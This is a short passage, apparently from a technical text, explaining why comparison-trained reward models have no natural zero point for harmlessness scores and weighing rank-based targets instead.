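Applying that target to other prompts is harder. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so two that fit the comparisons equally well could give B harmlessness scores of 4 and 7, and B would meet a target of 5 under only one of them. A more reliable target would be a rank, such as "more harmless than 80% of the original model's responses to this prompt". On a dangerous request, though, even the top fifth of responses may not be safe enough.
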